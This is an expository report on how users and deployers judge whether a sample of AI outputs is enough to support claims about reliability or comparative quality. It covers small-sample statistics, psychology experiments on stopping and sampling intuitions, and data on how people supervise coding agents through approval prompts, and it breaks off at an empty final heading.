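# How users judge whether they have seen enough of an AI system's behaviour

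## What a sample of outputs can show

People who use an AI system, or decide whether to deploy one, see only a small part of what it does. They try some inputs, read the outputs, and at some point conclude that the system is reliable, unreliable, or better than the one they had before. A sufficiency judgement is the decision that the examples seen so far are enough to accept or reject such a claim. These judgements are a topic in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems. Few studies directly measure when people stop testing an AI system, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments in psychology and HCI. Statistics is also needed, because judging whether a sample is too small requires knowing what a sample of that size could support.

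A manager at an online shop is considering a customer-support assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The manager types in ten questions, gets ten good answers, and wants to switch the assistant on for all customers, who send about 2,000 questions a month. How much do the ten answers show?

### Outputs, inputs and the failure rate

An output is one response or action that the system produces for one input. Outputs vary partly because of chance inside the system. A language model writes piece by piece and usually picks each piece at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) points out that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Scores also depend on how prompts are worded.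 In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) rephrased test prompts without changing their meaning, and the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, changed.

Outputs also vary because some inputs are harder than others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from NIST, the US government's standards institute, separates this variation from chance variation. In one of its examples, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less on any single question but more from one question to the next. The same average can therefore come from a system that is reliable on most questions and almost always fails a few, or from one that is inconsistent on all of them.

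The manager uses the ten questions to learn about the input population, which is all the questions that customers will send, in their real proportions. The ten questions and their answers are the sample. The failure rate is the share of the input population on which the assistant does not do what the shop wants (a question that goes wrong half the time counts as half a failure). NIST makes the same distinction for formal tests, between "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" over the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second.

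### "It can", "it rarely fails" and "it is better"

"It works" could mean several things here, and the evidence they call for is very different.

The weakest reading of a sample is that the assistant can do something, such as explain the returns policy or answer in Portuguese. One genuine success is enough to show this, but a right answer to a yes-or-no question may be a lucky guess, and the manager has to be able to tell a correct explanation of the policy from a fluent wrong one. Once those doubts are settled, further successes add nothing to the claim, and a later failure doesn't refute it.

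Switching the assistant on for everyone depends on a stronger claim, that it fails no more often than some set limit. This is a reliability claim about the whole input population, so no single output can establish it. A single failure does refute the claim that the assistant never fails, which is one reason a bad answer early in a test can feel much more informative than a good one. To assess any more realistic limit, the manager has to count failures across a sample of outputs.

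The claim that assistant A is better than assistant B is about the difference between their failure rates. The manager could be fairly sure that A's rate is lower without knowing either rate well, or could know both rates roughly and still have no idea which is lower.

Ten good answers establish the "can" claim for those ten questions. People easily go on to infer the other two claims, and the arithmetic shows how far these go beyond the evidence.

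### Ten good answers, no failures

If the assistant's failure rate is p, the chance that it answers one randomly chosen question well is 1 − p, and the chance that it answers n of them all well is (1 − p)^n. An assistant that fails on 5% of questions has about a 60% chance of answering ten without a failure, so the manager's perfect ten would be unremarkable. The chance is 35% at a 10% failure rate and 11% at 20%, so even at 20% a perfect ten would take only a little luck. In the shop, a 5% failure rate means 100 bad answers a month, and a 20% rate means 400.

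To turn this into a bound, ask how high p would have to be before a clean run became surprising. The usual convention for "surprising" is a chance of one in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten questions. Taking logarithms of both sides of the original equation gives a simpler approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

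| Questions, all answered well | Upper bound on the failure rate (exact) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

The bounds are one-sided because the manager wants to know only how high the failure rate could be. The 95% describes the method. An assistant that fails on more than 26% of questions would get through ten without a failure less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's failure rate is below 26%, though people often read it that way. The 95% also depends on the manager having settled on ten questions beforehand, since checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look good can change the calculation.

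Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They recommended 3/n for series of more than 30 patients (for smaller series, as the table shows, it gives a slightly high figure). Like the manager, these surgeons had a run of good results and were tempted to conclude that there was no risk.

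The ten answers don't rule out that the assistant fails a quarter of the time, but they don't suggest it either, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. The drug-safety work describes a resulting paradox, in which a regulator who classifies an unobserved side effect by its 3/n upper bound can end up listing it as more common than it really is.

Some statisticians object to the whole procedure because it ignores what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no failure has occurred, the analyst should include all the available information in the calculation as a prior, a statement of which failure rates were plausible before the test, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right when the information is good. If the same assistant has run for a year at a similar shop with a 2% failure rate, it would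 be silly for the manager to treat 26% as plausible. But then most of the confidence comes from the other shop's year and very little from the ten questions, and a manager whose only prior is a good feeling about the product has no such evidence.

### One failure in ten

Now suppose that one of the ten answers is wrong. The observed success rate is 90%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method whose ranges would include the true rate about 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

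The textbook formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For nine successes in ten, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 9.5 points, which gives an interval of 71% to 109%, although a rate above 100% is impossible. The result is worse for ten successes in ten, because the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, implying certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both faults in results from a real 20-question test of tool use. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. With few observations they may not.) In the paper's simulations, the textbook intervals were still somewhat too narrow at 100 questions, capturing the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%.

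They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate rather than the observed one. For nine successes in ten, the interval runs from about 60% to about 98%. At a true rate of 60%, the standard error is 15.5 points, so the observed 90% is 30 points away, just within the limit of 30.4.

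So the manager who has seen nine good answers and one bad one may have an assistant that fails one customer in fifty, or one that fails two in five. Even this wide interval is approximate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the Wilson interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, but drops to 89% with 11 examples and a true success rate of 95%, which is close to the manager's case. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) presents a statistics package for small AI evaluations that reports nothing below 15 examples, so the manager's ten would be too few. Arawjo describes that cutoff as only loosely informed by simulations.

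### Comparing two assistants

The manager tries a rival product, B, on the same ten questions. A answers all ten well and B answers eight well, so A looks clearly better.

Both assistants got eight of those questions right, so those eight don't help show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that in any paired test, items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better, so the effective sample size is the number of disagreements. Here there are two. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and two tosses land the same way half the time. For the result to be surprising at the one-in-twenty level, the manager would need at least six disagreements, all in A's favour (the chance of six tosses landing alike is about 3%). B would have to fail at least six of the ten questions, and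 A would have to get all of those right, so a ten-question comparison can do little more than tell a good assistant from a terrible one.

Researchers planning a comparison can estimate in advance what differences it is likely to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines power as the probability that an experiment detects a specified effect when the effect is present; researchers usually aim for 80%. The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest gap the test would detect with that probability for a given number of examples. Smaller gaps can still show up in the results, but less reliably. In *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) compare a dataset to a telescope and its power to the telescope's resolution.

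For small tests the resolution is poor. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), an experiment on language-model decisions, 20 runs in each of two conditions could reliably reveal only a difference of more than 40 percentage points, while pooling more than 14,000 runs brought the figure down to about 2. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested whether computer-operating agents leak private information, could resolve a gap of 17.2 points with 50 cases and 11.7 with 117. The exact figures depend on how common failures are, but the pattern is general. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for two systems that answer the same questions:

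N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

Here δ is the gap to detect, σ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference in score, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% convention and the 80% power. Because δ is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions. If the manager's two assistants disagree on one question in ten and the real gap is 5 points, the formula gives about 300 shared questions. In Kotawala's worked example, where one system is right 65% of the time and the other 60%, it gives 1,028.

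Estimating the first system's rate alone, to within 5 points either way, would take about 350 questions. The comparison needs three times as many, partly because it combines the errors of two uncertain rates and partly because an 80% chance of detecting the difference is a stricter requirement than a 5-point margin of error. Giving both systems the same questions cancels some of the noise, since a hard question tends to be hard for both, but a comparison still takes many questions. In practice, comparisons also need more questions because the gaps people care about between two decent products are small, often much smaller than the margin of error they would accept when judging one.

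Professional evaluations can also be too small to tell two systems apart. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents on 100 expert-written tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on 53 tasks, Astra scored higher on 41, and they tied on six. Opus led by 3.6 points overall, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7, so the result did not show which was better. The same tasks easily separated Opus from Claude Fable 5.1, because the gap was 20.8 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test in twelve languages, has only about 26 items per language. At a stricter 1% threshold, two systems that disagree on a quarter of those items would have to differ by 34 points for the test to reliably tell them apart. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language, whereas most people who have tried two chatbots on a handful of questions are willing to say which is better.

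### Independence and a representative sample

These numbers hold only if the examples are independent and the sample is representative. Examples are independent if, given the overall failure rate, knowing the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. A sample is representative if each kind of input appears in it about as often as in the input population.

Multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is valid only if the outputs are independent. If five of the manager's questions are about refunds and five about delivery, and the assistant has each policy either entirely right or entirely wrong, the ten questions amount to two examples, and the upper bound after a run with no errors is 78% instead of 26%. Real cases are less extreme, but dependence still increases the uncertainty. When Kotawala checked the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam-style questions, four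 of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were too small for the test to detect at the usual statistical power. Accounting for similarities between questions within a subject raised the count to six. Repeated outputs for the same input can also be correlated, and Broadwater (2026) cautions in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that calculations assuming independence may then understate the uncertainty.

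Representativeness is easier to get wrong, and the error is harder to notice. People who try out a support assistant tend to type the first questions that come to mind, such as opening hours and "where is my order?". Suppose that 70% of real customer questions are this easy and the assistant fails on 1% of them, while the other 30% are about disputed charges and half-returned orders and it fails on 40% of those. The overall failure rate is close to 13%, or more than 250 bad answers a month. A test of ten questions drawn at random from the real mix would show no failures about 26% of the time, compared with 90% for a test of ten easy questions.

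Asking more questions of the same kind does not fix this. A hundred easy questions without a failure would support a 3% bound on the failure rate for easy questions, but not for questions about disputed charges. The formula cannot account for this difference because its only input is n, the number of questions. Drawing the test questions at random from last month's customer emails would give a much more representative sample, though customers may write differently to a machine than they did to the staff.

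A convenient selection can mislead more when failures are spread less evenly across inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school maths problems and generated around 100,000 versions of each by swapping names and numbers. One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. For gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, 82% of all failures on that problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, which doesn't look like a hard value. The model rarely failed on other values. The other two models in the study had similar weaknesses, with a single value accounting for 86% of failures on one problem and 81% on another. Someone who tried the juggling problem only with halves, thirds and quarters would have concluded that the model had mastered it.

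### When the demand is higher

The lower the claimed failure rate, the more examples are needed. To support "fails on at most 1% of questions", the manager needs 299 answers with no failures. For 0.1% the number is 2,995, and for 0.001% it is about 300,000.

Those numbers also assume a test with no failures, and a system that only just meets the standard will usually fail at least once. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% that the claim allows, gets through 299 questions without a failure only about 22% of the time. In practice the manager would have to allow for a few failures and ask more questions to compensate.

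Measuring a tiny failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about 10 million runs. Small differences in failure rate matter at scale, since over a million queries a system with 99.9% success fails 1,000 times and one with 99.999% fails ten times. To reduce the number of runs, Kim and colleagues use an algorithm that learns which versions of a problem tend to cause failures, draws most of its tests from those, and weights each result to correct for their over-representation. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. They could then distinguish between two models that both got more than 99.9% of a problem's versions right, one failing on 0.025% of them and the other on 0.061%.

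Skipping the weighting step would badly distort the estimate. Someone who tests only trick questions and counts the failures will make the assistant look far worse than customers would find it, just as the manager's easy questions make it look better. Kim and colleagues can weight the results because they built the input population and know exactly how common every version is. The manager has at best a folder of old emails from which to estimate how common each question is.

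## The judgement of having seen enough

The manager could keep testing for weeks with a folder of old emails, but at some point will stop and decide. The arithmetic gives the number of questions needed to support a claim, but the manager still has to choose the claim and decide how much work it is worth.

A sufficiency judgement has five parts:

- the claim, such as "it fails on at most 5% of customer questions";
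- the sample, here ten questions and their answers;
- prior knowledge, meaning whatever the manager knew about such assistants before typing the first question;
- the cost of being wrong, which runs both ways, since the manager can switch on a bad assistant or turn down a good one;
- the cost of looking further, which is mostly time.

A change in any of these can mean that the same ten answers are no longer enough. People can make the judgement without spelling out any of them, which makes it awkward to study. An observer who sees someone stop testing has to guess which claim they had in mind, or whether they ran out of time.

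### Trust, reliance, confidence and verification

A person can trust a system without having seen any of its behaviour. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, gave 102 Colombian students 30 written situations and asked them to place a slider between a chatbot and a human adviser. The students leaned towards the chatbot on factual matters and towards people on personal ones. They saw no output from either adviser, so the only examples they could have judged to be enough or too few were whatever they remembered of earlier chatbots.

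Reliance is acting on an output. If the manager pastes one of the assistant's answers into an email to a customer, the manager is relying on that answer, whatever they think of the assistant in general. When a deadline is close, people rely on systems they have barely looked at, and they leave other systems unused after testing them thoroughly and finding them good.

Confidence in one answer is even narrower. The manager wrote the returns policy and can therefore be certain that the assistant explained it correctly, but that certainty applies to only one question out of 2,000.

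Verification (checking one output against something outside the system) is the hardest to distinguish from a sufficiency judgement, because one can turn into the other within a minute. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while each spent half an hour on a real research task with a language model they chose. The participants mostly checked single claims. One noticed that a summary named the wrong version of a model but let it pass because "it amounts to the same thing". The same participant then checked where the paper's data came from, since that was the point of the task. Several others put off checking until they needed the information for a thesis or an article.

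Another participant, a researcher using a model to collect quotations from a paper, had received inaccurate quotations before and so checked the second one. Its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. The researcher accepted it as correct and didn't check the first quotation or the next two. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe the result as a "state of trust". In the terms used here, looking up the second quotation was verification, and letting it stand for the others looks like a sufficiency judgement based on a single check. That judgement was lenient, since the model had joined parts of two sentences. The researcher may also just not have wanted to look up any more quotations. The study shows that people do stop checking this early, but it can't show how often, because it had 16 participants and no count of when each stopped.

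### One failure, ten successes, two successes

A definition with five parts should explain cases where the number of examples seems to give the wrong answer.

Suppose the assistant reads out another customer's home address on the third question. The manager stops testing and rejects it, which is surely right. One failure in three questions is compatible with almost any overall failure rate, but the manager only has to reject the claim that the assistant leaks addresses rarely enough for the shop. The shop might tolerate one leak in 100,000 questions. An assistant that met that limit would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of leaking an address within three questions, so a single leak is strong evidence that this one doesn't meet it. Wrongly rejecting an assistant also does much less harm than leaking addresses. If the supplier then fixes the fault, the manager has a new claim to test, and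 the old failure is no longer enough to reject it.

Ten good answers, as the zero-failure bound showed, don't settle the claim that the assistant fails on at most 5% of questions.

A colleague might ask the same assistant twice for subject lines for the shop's newsletter, like both suggestions and decide to keep using it. Two examples are enough here because the colleague is concluding only that the assistant is worth asking again, a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, and the colleague reads every line before using it, so the sample keeps growing. If the colleague let the assistant send its subject lines unread, being wrong would have worse consequences and two examples would no longer be enough.

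### What the manager already knew

To see how much prior knowledge matters, start with a manager who has none and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Each possible rate p then gets a weight of (1 − p)^10, its chance of producing ten good answers, and the share of the total weight that lies above some rate x works out as (1 − x)^11. For x = 5%:

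0.95^11 ≈ 0.57

So after ten good answers there is still a 57% probability that the assistant fails on more than one question in twenty, down from 95% before the test. From the same starting point, the manager would need 58 good answers in a row to bring the probability below 5%.

A uniform prior is an odd choice for a commercial product, though, because it makes an assistant that fails nine times in ten as likely as one that fails one time in ten. Suppose the manager has learned from other shops that these assistants come in two equally common sorts: those with a working link to the order system, which fail on 1% of questions, and those without one, which fail on 20%. The first sort answers ten questions without a failure 90% of the time and the second 11% of the time, so the ten good answers make it 89% likely that the shop has the first sort. The manager learns much more from the same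 sample by knowing what the alternatives are, but would be badly misled if there were a third sort that failed on 7%.

All 16 researchers in the think-aloud study also drew on what they knew about the topic or the source. They tended to check a response when it clashed with that knowledge, and some accepted a response because it contained familiar authors and concepts. A lack of knowledge could also lead to either checking or acceptance. One participant, aware of being new to a subject, looked for its sources, but accepted an unfamiliar method in the same session, saying "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful".

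### What another ten questions are worth

Observing an AI system further is useful only if a possible result would change the user's decision. This is a standard idea in decision theory, and the two sorts of assistant are simple enough to illustrate it with numbers.

Suppose that switching on a good assistant gains the shop £1,000, and that switching on a bad one loses £4,000 before someone notices. If the chance that the assistant is good is 89%, switching it on has an expected gain of about £470, so a manager who had to decide now should switch it on. A perfect test would help only if the assistant were bad, which has a probability of 11%, and would then save £4,000. The test is therefore worth about £425, and no real test can be worth more.

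Asking ten more questions comes fairly close. With these stakes, one failure would be enough to reverse the decision. A bad assistant fails at least once in ten questions 89% of the time. A good one does so about 10% of the time, and the shop then loses the £1,000 by turning it down. After subtracting that loss, the ten extra questions are worth about £290 and take perhaps twenty minutes. Switching the assistant on after ten good answers is a sensible bet, but the manager would do better to ask ten more questions first.

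If a bad assistant would lose the shop only £400, it takes two failures to change the decision, and the ten extra questions are worth about £23. The manager's time costs roughly the same, so stopping at ten is reasonable.

### The case for stopping early

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that people who decide after considering one or a few possibilities are often following the best available policy. The paper is about thinking, not software testing. When asked how long a cake will stay in the oven, people seem to call to mind one or a few possible times, with more likely ones coming up more often, instead of weighing all of them. Vul and colleagues call each of these a sample, but this report uses "draw" to avoid confusion with a sample of outputs. Their argument has four premises.

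1. A person chooses between two actions. Each draw favours the better action with some probability p between 50% and 100%, and the person takes the action that most of the draws favour.
2. Most of the benefit comes from the first draw. If every value of p is equally likely, their formula makes a blind guess right 50% of the time, a choice after one draw 67%, after three draws 70%, and after an unlimited number only 75%.
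3. Each draw takes time that the person could spend on the next decision.
4. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a long series of decisions, and every mistake costs the same.

In an extreme case, someone has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct choice pays a dollar. Guessing blindly allows 100 choices and earns about $50. Thinking for one second before each action leaves time for only 50 choices, which earn at most $50 even if all are correct. In less extreme conditions, a small amount of thought is worthwhile. When a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one draw is best unless acting takes at least about ten times as long as drawing. Stopping rules that allow more draws when the first ones disagree lead to similarly small numbers.

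The conclusion follows from the premises, and some evidence suggests that people adjust in the direction it predicts. Across 25 experiments in which people guessed which of two outcomes would occur, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the money at stake and the number of draws inferred from people's choices, though the sums were measured in cents.

### Where the argument fails for AI systems

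Reading an AI system's output differs from calling a possibility to mind. Vul and colleagues draw this distinction and hold that "similar optimality considerations ought to apply" to gathering evidence from the world. That seems fair as far as the time it takes is concerned. But they also say that a few samples are enough for choosing an action and far too few for estimating the probability p, and a reliability claim is a claim about a rate. Ten good answers are plenty to show that the assistant is right more often than wrong, but the people at the shop were asking how often it is right.

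The stakes are also unequal. Vul and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, where five chambers out of six are harmless, so a person who considers only one or two possibilities will probably miss the fatal one. They suggest that people could deliberately give extra attention to high-stakes possibilities. For the manager, that would mean testing emails about disputed charges before emails about opening hours. A footnote in their paper adds that if a wrong choice costs twice what a right one earns, and p is below two thirds, even a perfectly informed person loses money by acting and would do better to stall. Their main analysis leaves such cases out. The manager can stall easily by letting the human staff keep answering the emails for another month.

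The model also assumes independent draws from the right distribution, but the first ten questions that come to a manager's mind are neither independent nor representative. Within the model, poor draws are a reason to stop even sooner, because each one adds less. That is correct if the manager can only stop or ask more questions of the same kind. But the manager can also take the next questions from the email folder, an option the model leaves out.

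For a decision to deploy, the most damaging objection is that one judgement gets used many times. Vul and colleagues accept that people should look longer when they can reuse what they find. At two minutes a question, a test of 300 questions takes the manager ten hours, or 1.5 seconds for each of the 24,000 questions that customers send in a year. "One and done" is a good defence of glancing at a chatbot's recipe and starting to cook, but a poor one of switching the assistant on for everybody after glancing at ten answers.

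### When people stop

The experiments that measure stopping most directly don't involve AI. Many of them study "decisions from experience", in which people learn about a gamble by trying it instead of reading the odds. *The description-experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews this work. In the set-up closest to testing a product, a participant sees two buttons, each with a hidden gamble behind it. Each practice press shows one payoff, and the participant can press as often as they like before making the one choice that counts.

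People tend to stop after only a few presses and then choose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warrant. People who read the odds instead give rare outcomes too much weight. Small samples explain most of the difference. An outcome that occurs on one press in ten doesn't appear in almost half of all runs of seven presses, and people can't account for a loss they have never seen. Some of the difference remains even when researchers nearly eliminate this sampling error, so larger samples would not remove it entirely. For an AI system, the rare outcome would be an occasional serious failure. Brief testing seems likely to make people neglect it in the same way, but these experiments didn't test that.

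People also look at less than they expect to. *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, by Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues, describes an experiment by Klein and O'Brien in which participants predicted that they would view 16 paintings before deciding whether they liked a style, but viewed three.

Bai and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,565 participants. They showed participants computer-generated faces, each with the amount that person had supposedly shared or given to charity, and asked them to predict the amounts for new faces. Across the full set of faces, appearance was unrelated to generosity. But in most conditions the experimenters chose the first examples (11, five or three, depending on the experiment) so that people with narrower faces always gave more, or always gave less. Participants could then view more faces or stop. Bai and colleagues call their explanation "insufficient statistical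 learning", meaning that people quickly and accurately pick up a pattern from a few examples, then stop before they have seen enough to correct it.

In the first experiment, participants who were free to stop viewed less than a fifth of the 121 faces, despite a warning in bold type that small samples can mislead. They held on to more of the false pattern than participants who had to view every face. In the fourth experiment, participants started with only three examples and could earn a bonus for accuracy that raised their total pay by up to 150%. On average, they viewed ten of the remaining 22 faces, but their predictions still followed the first three.

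Whether this was too little depends on the effort or expense of looking, just as it did for the manager. Bai and colleagues compared their participants with simulated ideal learners. In the third experiment, where people viewed nine extra faces, a learner for whom looking took no effort would have viewed 15 to 20. Nine becomes the best number if each face carries a suitable penalty for effort, but the researchers picked that penalty for illustration, and nobody knows how much the participants minded the effort. The sixth experiment used money. For each new face, participants could pay two cents for a hint showing what that person gave last time, and a correct guess earned five. Buying all 30 hints would have earned about 90 cents, against about 15 for guessing without them, yet two thirds of the participants bought fewer than ten. This is partly excusable because they didn't know beforehand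 that the hints were perfectly accurate, but they could have found out cheaply by buying a few.

What made people stop is less clear. A neat opening pattern seems to have had little effect, since participants viewed about as many faces after a perfect pattern as after none. When the opening examples were random, the strength of the pattern had almost no correlation with the number of faces viewed (0.04). Bai and colleagues cite work by Prager and colleagues in which people judged a person from a list of traits and stopped sooner when the first traits were negative or extreme. A bad first answer might similarly lead people to stop testing an AI system sooner, but there is no direct evidence of this.

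### Checking AI agents over time

Field data on AI comes mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Users could approve each action first or let the agent run unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 past sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

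Anthropic interprets this as trust accumulating gradually, and many of these users may well have judged that they had seen enough. If so, they had far better samples than the manager, since they had watched the agent do hundreds of pieces of their own work. There are other explanations, though. The product asked for approval by default, so some users may always have wanted fewer prompts and only later found the setting. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it. And experienced users kept supervising. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

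Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still saw approval prompts approved 97% of them. These users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were still willing to say no. A high approval rate isn't a fault in itself if nearly all the commands are safe. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% did when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

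That decline may reflect people deciding that they had seen enough harmless prompts, but tiredness or habit would produce the same numbers, and testers weren't asked why they clicked. Accumulated experience can't explain most of the failure, because more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. Testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the prompts with an automated check. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used that check unless the user chose another setting, so later figures on unattended use will reflect the default as well as users' decisions.

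## Intuitions about sample size and accuracy

Stopping after a few examples does little harm if users know how little those examples show. Whether they know this depends on their sampling intuition, an untaught sense of how much a sample shows, given its size and make-up. Psychologists have studied this intuition for more than fifty years, mostly with questions about coins and experiments, and HCI researchers now study it with AI systems. Their results seem to contradict each other. In some experiments people draw hasty conclusions from a handful of results, and in others they hardly change their minds after seeing many.

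### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked psychologists at two professional meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, with z = 2.23 (the size of the effect divided by its standard error). They then asked how likely it was that a test of ten more people would give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

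If the true effect is exactly as large as the one in the first experiment, halving the number of people divides the expected z by √2, which gives 1.58. The new group's z must reach 1.645 to be significant, so it will fall short slightly more often than not.

The law of large numbers guarantees that very large random samples resemble the population they come from. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents, who were professional psychologists, answered as if small samples did too, a mistake now known by the joking name "the law of small numbers". The manager can similarly ask how likely it is, after ten good answers, that the next ten will all be good. If the manager began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the answer is 11/21, or about 52%. The estimate should be higher if the manager has good reason to expect a reliable product, but the psychologists' answers suggest that many people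 would give a much higher estimate without such a reason.

People also expect later results in a random sample to offset unusual early ones. Tversky and Kahneman describe a random sample of 50 children from a city where the mean IQ is 100. The first child tested has an IQ of 150. Many people still expect the mean for all 50 to be 100. The correct expectation is 101, because the other 49 children should average 100.

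The most damaging habit may be looking for causes of random variation. In another question, a student finds a striking effect in 40 animals, repeats the experiment with 20 more, and gets a weaker effect in the same direction. The difference between the two results is far from statistically significant, yet the most common recommendation, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for an explanation. Someone who can explain every discrepancy never notices sampling variation and so never learns how large it is. Suppose the manager's first ten questions produce no failures and the next ten produce two. Two failures that fall at random among twenty questions both land in the same batch of ten 47% of the time, so the manager would have little reason to suspect that the supplier had changed something.

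The best-known demonstration appears in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Students were asked which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys, and most of those who answered thought the two would record about the same number. The small hospital would have about 55 such days a year (15%) and the large one about 25 (7%). Likewise, a team that reads 15 of an assistant's outputs a day will see more days with an alarming share of bad outputs, and more days with none, than a team that reads 45.

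### Too little weight for large samples

If people ignore sample size, they should also underestimate how much a large sample shows. Tversky and Kahneman mention in a footnote that another psychologist, Ward Edwards, argued in 1968 that people are less certain than their data justify, which he called conservatism. They remark that their own respondents "can hardly be described as conservative".

Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, tested the same people for both errors and paid them for accuracy. They had a computer generate a million sets of coin flips and asked how often various results had occurred. On short runs, the participants made the familiar error. On average, they thought a head would follow nine heads in a row only 32% to 37% of the time, though fewer than half of them seem to have believed this. On sets of a thousand flips, they made the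 opposite error and expected the results to stray from an even split more than they do. The number of heads falls below 488 or above 512 in 43% of such sets, but the participants' average answers put it there in 53%.

Participants' estimates depended on how the researchers asked the question. In the first experiment, participants put the chance of exactly five heads in ten flips at 20% when they had to divide the probability among all eleven possible results, and at 39% when the only alternative was "anything else". The true figure is 25%. After allowing for this effect, Benjamin and colleagues concluded, contrary to earlier work, that people's beliefs about sets of ten flips were fairly accurate.

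The answers also contradicted each other. Participants thought that after nine heads, the next flip would be heads about half as often as tails, which would make nine heads in ten flips at least 20 times as common as ten heads. When they estimated the frequency of those two results directly, the ratio was about ten, which is correct. So people do not consistently apply a single mistaken theory of sampling, and a result from one kind of question may not carry over to another.

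Both errors are commonly described as attending to the strength of evidence, such as the share of answers that were good, and neglecting its weight, meaning the number of answers. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, apply this idea to machine learning. They suggest that software should report "80 out of 100" instead of "80%", because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts, though the review includes no experiment that tests this on machine-learning output. To someone choosing an assistant, 9 good answers out of 10 can look better than 85 out of 100. The Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98% for the first and from 77% to 91% for the second, so the larger test gives much stronger evidence that the assistant is not far worse than its score.

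### Stating a belief before seeing the data

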